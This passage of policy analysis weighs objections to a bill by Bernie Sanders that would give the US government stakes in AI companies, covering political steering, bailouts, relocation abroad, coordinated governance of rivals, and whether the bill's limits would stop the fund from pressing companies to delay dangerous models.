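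Critics of public stakes doubt that the government would use them well. In The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026), the policy analyst Tad DeHaven warns that any later administration could use the stakes to steer companies towards whatever outcomes it wanted. Presumably it could push for less caution as easily as for more. Kimball's *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) argues that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids the fund from rescuing them, but Congress could find the money elsewhere. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square expected companies to move abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters abroad while its managers stayed in the United States, but it could not tax one that foreigners founded elsewhere.

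American Action Forum's *AI* raises the most important economic objection. The government's directors at rival companies would all represent the same owner, so they might manage the industry as a whole instead of making each company compete. Companies might also use these directors to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.

People worried about catastrophic risk have a strong reason to favor a common owner, because an owner with half of every American AI company could press them all to delay a dangerous model. A company that delays alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. But Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their "competitive conduct", and a joint delay might well count. If it did, the fund's directors would have to argue for caution at each company separately, while its rivals at home and abroad remained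 free to go ahead.
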